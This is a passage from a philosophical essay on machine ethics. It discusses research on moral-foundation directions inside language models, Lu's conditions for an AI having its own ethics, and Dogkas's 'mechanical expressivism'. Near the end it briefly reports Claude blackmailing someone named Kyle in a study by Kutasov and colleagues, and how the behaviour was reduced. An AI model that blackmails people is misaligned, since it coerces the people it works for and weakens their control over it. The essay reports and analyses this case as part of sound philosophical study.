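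Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity of 14 openly available models, now several generations old, as each model read stories about cruelty. This activity is a long list of numbers. The researchers subtracted the average activity for stories about other kinds of wrong, and the difference is a direction in the space of possible activity. They found such directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A model's activity tended to lie further along the fairness direction when it read Reddit comments that people had labelled as being about fairness. Adding more of a direction to the activity while a model was answering shifted its moral judgments predictably. The directions were already present before developers trained the models to behave as assistants, so the models had acquired them from text alone.

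This is good evidence that a system can learn from people's writing how they sort moral matters. Hägerström's visitor could have learned this too. A model can represent fairness and use that representation to answer questions without favouring fairness.

### Whether a machine can value anything

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks what an AI system would need to have ethics of its own, not just its designers'. He proposes three conditions. The system must be able to work out which moral principles it should follow, not only apply those it is given. It must form intentions to do what is right by those principles. It must also be able to examine the principles, notice inconsistencies and revise them. Lu thinks no present system meets these conditions, but future ones might.

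None of the conditions requires consciousness or feeling. Lu defends this by analogy with board games. When the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people attributed its success to fast calculation and rules written by humans. AlphaGo, which later beat the best Go players, found strategies that professionals then studied and copied. Many people were willing to say that it understood Go, whether or not it was conscious. Lu thinks we should likewise credit a system with its own ethics if that best explains what it does.

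The comparison is imperfect because AlphaGo shows its understanding by winning, and morality has no agreed standard of success like winning at Go. If a machine produced a startling new moral principle, we would have no agreed way to tell whether it was an insight or a malfunction. Lu's first condition may also be too strict. He denies that language models reason morally, because they predict text and can't derive the principles they should follow. But most people take their principles from parents and neighbours, and few could derive them. If a person can make a borrowed principle her own by living with and defending it, the origin of a machine's principles should not disqualify the machine either.

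Lu then argues that emotivism fits such machines badly, because a system could meet all three conditions without having emotions or desires. He finds the usual forms of cognitivism no easier to apply, because they treat a moral judgment as a belief, and a machine may not have beliefs in the human sense. He expects both theories to need substantial revision.

He may be right about Ayer's version of emotivism, but later noncognitivists have more to say. Lu's second condition requires a machine to form something very like Gibbard's plans, so a machine that met it would make moral judgments in Gibbard's sense, whether or not it had feelings. Stevenson's view that attitudes are dispositions gives a similar result, and so does direction of fit. If a state leads a machine to change the world to match it, the state works like a desire. The same reasoning helps cognitivists, since a state that the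 machine revises to match the evidence works like a belief. An opponent has to say what is missing from these states, and emotivists can answer "feeling" more easily than cognitivists can.

Machines already produce moral sentences, which raises the question of what those sentences mean. In *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, a 2026 workshop paper, Dogkas proposes that a language model has no moral beliefs and does not track moral facts. In his view, when it calls something unjust, it expresses a statistical average of the attitudes in its training text. Dogkas builds on Ayer and Blackburn, and calls his view "mechanical expressivism".

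Dogkas worries that people who rely on such systems for moral advice may come to think more alike, because a model that reproduces the most common attitudes will tend to filter out unusual ones. Huang and colleagues found near-perfect agreement among models, and between models and the average person, which gives this worry some support.

As an account of meaning, the proposal has a problem with the word "express". For Ayer and Stevenson, a speaker expresses an attitude she has, and Dogkas says the model has none. An average of many people's attitudes may not belong to anybody. If half of a country loves bullfighting and half hates it, the average is indifference, which nobody feels. On Dogkas's description, a model is more like a loudspeaker playing a recording of a crowd booing, which does not itself disapprove of the referee, or like a survey that reports what people think. A survey can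 be accurate or inaccurate, so the survey comparison would bring the model's statements closer to subjectivism than to emotivism.

Dogkas also argues from John Searle's "Chinese room". Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, though he understands none of them. He concluded that no program understands anything merely by manipulating symbols. Many philosophers reject this conclusion. If it is correct, a model does not understand "unjust", so it can neither state that a law is unjust nor condemn the law. The argument therefore counts as much against mechanical expressivism as against the view that models state moral facts.

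The word "average" is also doubtful. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude's blackmail came from expectations it had picked up from its original training text, perhaps from science fiction about dangerous machines. They reduced it with material based on a document that Anthropic wrote, which was not an average of public opinion. Dogkas describes later training as pushing models towards the majority view, but it can push them towards whatever view the developers choose. Yu and colleagues add that the models they studied are "not merely stochastic parrots", a common name for systems that string words together without regard to meaning. Dogkas could accept their findings, since a model can have an orderly internal map of human attitudes without having any attitudes itself.

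If Stevenson was right about attitudes, it also matters how far a machine's dispositions carry over to new situations. A model that refuses to blackmail Kyle, but would blackmail someone in a story unlike its training examples, has a disposition too narrow to count as opposition to blackmail. If a later model refused to blackmail anyone in any situation, gave its reasons and tried to stop others from doing it, it would have most of what makes the tired tax inspector an opponent of fraud. An emotivist who thinks opposition also requires guilt and indignation could still deny that the model is against anything.
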